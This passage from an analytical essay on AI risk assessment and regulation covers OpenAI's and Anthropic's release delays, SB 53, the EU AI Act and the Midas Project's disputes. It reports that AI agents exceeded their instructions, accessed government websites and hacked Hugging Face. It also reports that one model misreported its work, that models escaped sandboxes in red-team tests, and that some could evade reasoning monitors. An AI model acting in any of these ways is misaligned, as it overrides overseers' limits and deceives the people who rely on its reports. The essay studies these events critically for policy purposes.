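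None of OpenAI's capability thresholds covers dishonesty, so the decision seems to have rested on the judgement of its safety staff. It is encouraging that a finding outside the formal thresholds counted. But this is the easiest kind of safety finding for a company to act on, because customers would be annoyed by an agent that misreports its work. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable, so it gave up perhaps a few months of sales. The company was also under unusual scrutiny. It had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day.

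Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision, but some found it odd to praise. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said nobody would debate whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions, so that they would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Outsiders can praise OpenAI for holding a model back, but they cannot know which models it released despite similar arguments against doing so.

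The halt in training lasted about a month. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments and set its strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The delay let OpenAI find faults that it would otherwise have carried into its next training run.

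### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the autumn, although their system card repeated the higher misalignment rating from the company's August risk report and described the models as its strongest yet for cybersecurity. A risk rated "low" may well be acceptable, but Anthropic had not said beforehand which rating would stop a release, so nobody can tell whether the increase came close to stopping this one.

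On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), announcing that the company would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

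These are real costs for a company competing closely with OpenAI and Google. Anthropic accepted them without waiting for anyone else, nine months after giving up its promise to pause. The pause in releases probably costs it the most, since it holds back products customers would pay for. Anthropic will also decide when its filters have improved enough, much as OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

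The six-week training delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Other developers keep working during the delay, and Anthropic continues smaller-scale research, so its researchers can keep finding better methods and apply them when the large run starts.

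The estimate comes from a model of AI progress with many uncertain inputs, and the delay in dangerous capabilities is only one measure of the benefit. Anthropic said it wanted the time for security and alignment. If its engineers fix a flaw that would have let someone steal the model, the six weeks will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The estimate matters more for claims that one company's delay can slow the whole AI race.

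### Reviews after rollout in ordinary companies

Ordinary companies rarely announce that they have postponed an AI tool, so most of the evidence about them comes from interviews. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. They found that organisations most often dealt with harmful effects only after the press or a regulator had put pressure on them. A review prompted by such pressure will almost always come after the rollout.

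In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethical review into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in organisations that prioritised product launches. Their work also had trouble competing with goals that managers could measure, and people who raised problems often risked their own careers. Deng and colleagues' larger review of 161 studies is consistent with these findings.

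None of this research measures what proportion of assessments take place after launch. Interviews show that some do, and why, but finding the proportion would require the assessment and launch dates for a random sample of tools. Companies have those dates but seldom publish them.

A late review can find a fault after it has already affected hiring decisions. Suppose the retail chain switches on its ranking tool in October, in time for Christmas hiring, and plans the bias trial for January. If 8,000 of the year's 20,000 applications arrive before then, the tool will have marked down any career breaks in them by the time anyone discovers the fault. The chain can still correct it for the other 12,000, but it will have filled the Christmas jobs. The head of recruitment will also have reported the tool as a success, which makes an unfavourable result harder to accept than it would have been in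 September.

The chain did this because it wanted the tool before its busiest season and the trial would have taken time from people who were already short of it, not because a rival forced it to.

### How much competition explains

Competition is the best explanation for the weakened commitments. Some companies give it as their reason, OpenAI wrote it into its framework, and the timing fits, since the pledges loosened as the models became more valuable. The stated reason deserves some suspicion, because a company sounds more responsible blaming its rivals than admitting that it wants the revenue. But cost alone would not explain why the new promises so often depend on what other companies do. A company that found safeguards too expensive would have no reason to offer to keep them if its competitors did the same.

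The evidence that competition has shortened testing is weaker. The accounts from 2024 and 2025 describe tests being scheduled around launch dates, and the three weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 left little time to test either for longer. But automated tests have become faster, and developers have not published how long their tests take. Competition has probably shortened some assessments, but by how much is unknown.

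Pressure to release explains very little of the other gaps in assessments. The Dutch government has no competitors, yet its assessments had gaps too. Hospitals that skipped local tests probably lacked money and skill, and the gap in Anthropic's classifiers came from a faulty setting. The low scores SaferAI gave for risk analysis are probably due more to missing methods than to haste.

The two halts at OpenAI and the delay at Anthropic also show that competition does not decide every case. Both companies stopped work in the industry's most competitive year so far. But they stopped only for weeks, on terms they set themselves, and after a summer of embarrassing incidents. These conditions made caution easier, and companies might decide differently in a year with fewer incidents and a closer race.

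A minimum testing period for every frontier developer would remove some of this pressure, because no company would lose customers to a rival by complying. But it would not give METR harder tasks for the next Mythos model, or help a hospital that has no one to run a bias test.

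## Do legal duties make assessments deeper?

The main AI laws require companies to assess risks, write down the results and sometimes show them to a regulator. None of these laws sets a minimum testing period, and they mostly let each company decide how to test and how much risk to accept.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those used to rank job applicants, score credit or mark exams. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The developer has to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds it chose beforehand. It must reduce the risks until it judges the remainder acceptable. For hiring tools and most other high-risk uses, the developer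 certifies its own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the retail chain's ranking tool before the vendor sells it.

Some deployers must separately assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who will be affected and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if it causes harm, then notify the authorities of the results. The duty applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that used the ranking tool would have to do the assessment but the retail chain would not, even though applicants to both face the same risk of an unfair ranking.

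These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, so vendors have some reason to launch before the deadline and change little afterwards.

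### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks (those that could affect society as a whole), report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has refused to.

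A signatory writes a safety framework with measurable risk tiers and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before release. It must consider the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

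The Code is also meant to prevent companies from settling for the industry's lowest standard. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). A company can't meet that standard by copying a careless rival. But to enforce it, officials have to establish where the forefront is, and specialists disagree about the basic methods.

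### How SB 53 works

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments under the framework, including the results and how far any outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

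New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois has followed with SB 315. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal system that would codify all three state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California, SB 53 |
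|---|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Check before release | Usually the developer's own | Report to the AI Office; under the Code, usually outside evaluators as well | None required |
| Power to take a system off the market | Yes | Yes | None in the law itself |
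| Highest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same | $1 million per violation |

### Why a vague promise is safer

SB 53 gives developers a reason to make vague commitments, although SaferAI scored frameworks higher for "we will" than for "we may consider". Suppose one developer's framework commits it to 20 working days of outside testing before every release, and another's commits it to outside testing "where appropriate". If both give the testers ten days, their assessments are equally deep. But only the first developer has broken its framework and could owe California $1 million, so its lawyers will probably suggest less specific wording before the next release.

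The fine is also small for a frontier developer. In the earlier example of a four-week delay, the developer was $10 million better off releasing its model immediately. If its framework had promised the delay, a $1 million fine would still leave it $9 million ahead, even if it were certain to be fined. If the state caught only one such breach in ten, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to change the decision. Under the EU's rules, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

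SB 53 sets minimum requirements, but a company can still cover every required topic in its framework by writing that it will use its judgement. The framework has to explain how the developer sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from its internal use of models. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

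The law's defenders answer that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench methods that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on the companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. In this view, even a poor first framework is useful, because legislators can learn from it what to require next.

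This is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure, but it depends on verification. Ziosi and the other contributors acknowledge that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They say the state has yet to settle other questions, including how detailed frameworks must be. Several of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. The report discloses these moves.

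### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute about SB 53 arose from unclear wording in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability, according to Fortune (2026). It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the model's safety report.

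The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, Fortune reported. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule, so a developer that writes an unclear promise may benefit from the ambiguity.

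### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU Code. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had departed from it three times, with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. As Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model in the EU Code's four categories and giving it a tier from one to three in each. The system cards for the three releases contain no tiers and no sections that match the categories.

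OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had tested the models under the older framework and published the results, including Astra's Critical rating for cyberattacks.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned risk tiers and kept them private or never assigned them, because the wording of its *Frontier Governance Framework* is consistent with both. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it free to omit them. It defines tiers for only three of the four categories, and calls its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, "exploratory". It promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but does not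 say that those details will include the tiers. But it also writes, without qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the residual risk.

The missing label hardly matters for cyberattacks, because OpenAI describes Tier 3 in almost the same way as Critical in the older framework, so readers can infer that Astra belongs in Tier 3. The omission is more serious for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. In the new framework, a model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it works at roughly the level of a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after its models had attacked Hugging Face, so readers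 had good reason to want to know which tier OpenAI would assign it for loss of control.

OpenAI has a fair argument about the labels, since it never clearly promised to publish them. Its position on loss of control looks weaker. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework, and OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made that estimate for Astra, the results should appear in the published summary, with or without a tier. No court has ruled on the question, or on how to count violations. The maximum penalty for three releases would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation, and $9 million if each missing tier counted separately in the three categories that have tiers.

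### What California has done since

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the breach of Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls is reportable only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and none of those met the threshold either.

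Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits, so the veto matters more for the depth of assessments than for the hack.

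The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. He also accuses the company of stonewalling his investigation with blog posts and redacted messages.

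OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. It also says California's lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Bonta sued on grounds of unfair competition and public nuisance rather than under SB 53, according to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong. The suit asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from unfair competition, and to make each of the two OpenAI entities pay $2,500 per violation. Bonta seems to have found older, general laws more useful for this incident than the one California wrote for frontier AI. Florida, Texas and a group of eight other states have also sued OpenAI, and the remedies they want include a halt to new models until third parties have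 verified adequate guardrails. Such an order would go well beyond what SB 53 requires. But the cases are at an early stage, and no regulator appears to have penalised OpenAI over the missing tiers.

### Who verifies the assessment, and when

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to share. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a public assessment differs from the company's. METR and Anthropic had just disagreed in this way over the automated-research threshold.

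The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, several of which concern the assessment itself. Britain has no definition of acceptable harm, no legal right for the state to examine a model, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. Controls are insufficient on training and internal use, and on models whose weights the developer cannot recall. The committee also finds that incident reports are not compulsory, that the state has no power to stop a deployment, and that provision for compensation and for whistleblowers is weak.

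SB 53 would fill only a few of these gaps. It protects whistleblowers and requires some incident reports, but it lets a developer release a model without first showing its evidence to anyone. The summary can appear on the day of release, which is too late for a regulator who finds a mistake to prevent the first harm. EU law comes closer to filling the gaps, because the AI Office receives a report before release and the Commission can demand access to a model or have it withdrawn. But the developer can still release the model without the Office's approval of the report.

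The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. California instead lets companies choose their own rules and then holds them to those rules. Verification works much better with an outside standard. If a developer tested for ten days, an inspector can compare that with a required twenty, but can do little with a promise to test "where appropriate". However, a badly chosen requirement would be harder to change than a company's framework, which is the danger the Carnegie contributors want to avoid.

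### Have published assessments changed?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of assessments from before and after these duties began. OpenAI stopped treating manipulation as a critical risk in 2025, but brought it back in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to satisfy the EU Code. The new document also covers harms that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. The law has therefore broadened OpenAI's written policy, but it has not clearly changed the company's tests, since the manipulation category has no tiers and the later system cards have no section on it.

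A report's length is a poor guide to whether legal duties made the assessment deeper. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is far longer than its system cards needed to be under SB 53, but the company had published its pilot sabotage report before the law took effect and had made regular reports part of its own policy. Some of the extra detail may be due to the law and some to METR's criticism, but readers can't tell from the reports alone how much each contributed.

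The clearest example of fuller disclosure came from an investigation. OpenAI's disclosure in September described six incidents, but the attorney general's complaint states that the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may use different definitions, and the complaint is one side's account, but investigators with legal powers still obtained a count that readers of OpenAI's September post did not have. This is decent evidence for requiring companies to disclose information to a regulator, but much weaker evidence for duties that a company can meet by publishing a document of its own design.

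A better test will be possible after December 2027, when the EU's duties for hiring tools and similar systems begin. The Dutch count provides a rough baseline. It found that a third of the systems that government organisations considered high-risk in 2024 had no risk assessment. Auditors could repeat the count in 2028 and read a random sample of the assessments to see whether organisations have begun to test their tools or have only completed more forms.

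The number of fines alone will be weak evidence of whether legal duties make frontier developers' assessments deeper. New York City's hiring-tool law produced almost no findings of non-compliance while the city mostly waited for complaints, so an absence of fines may only mean that nobody looked for violations. Stronger evidence would be a regulator asking for the tests behind a rating, finding them inadequate, and making the company repeat them or hold back the model. The frameworks that companies publish after the first SB 53 penalty will also be informative. More numbers, dates and named testers would mean that the penalty had made assessments easier to check, while a change from "will" to "may" would mean that companies had responded by promising less.
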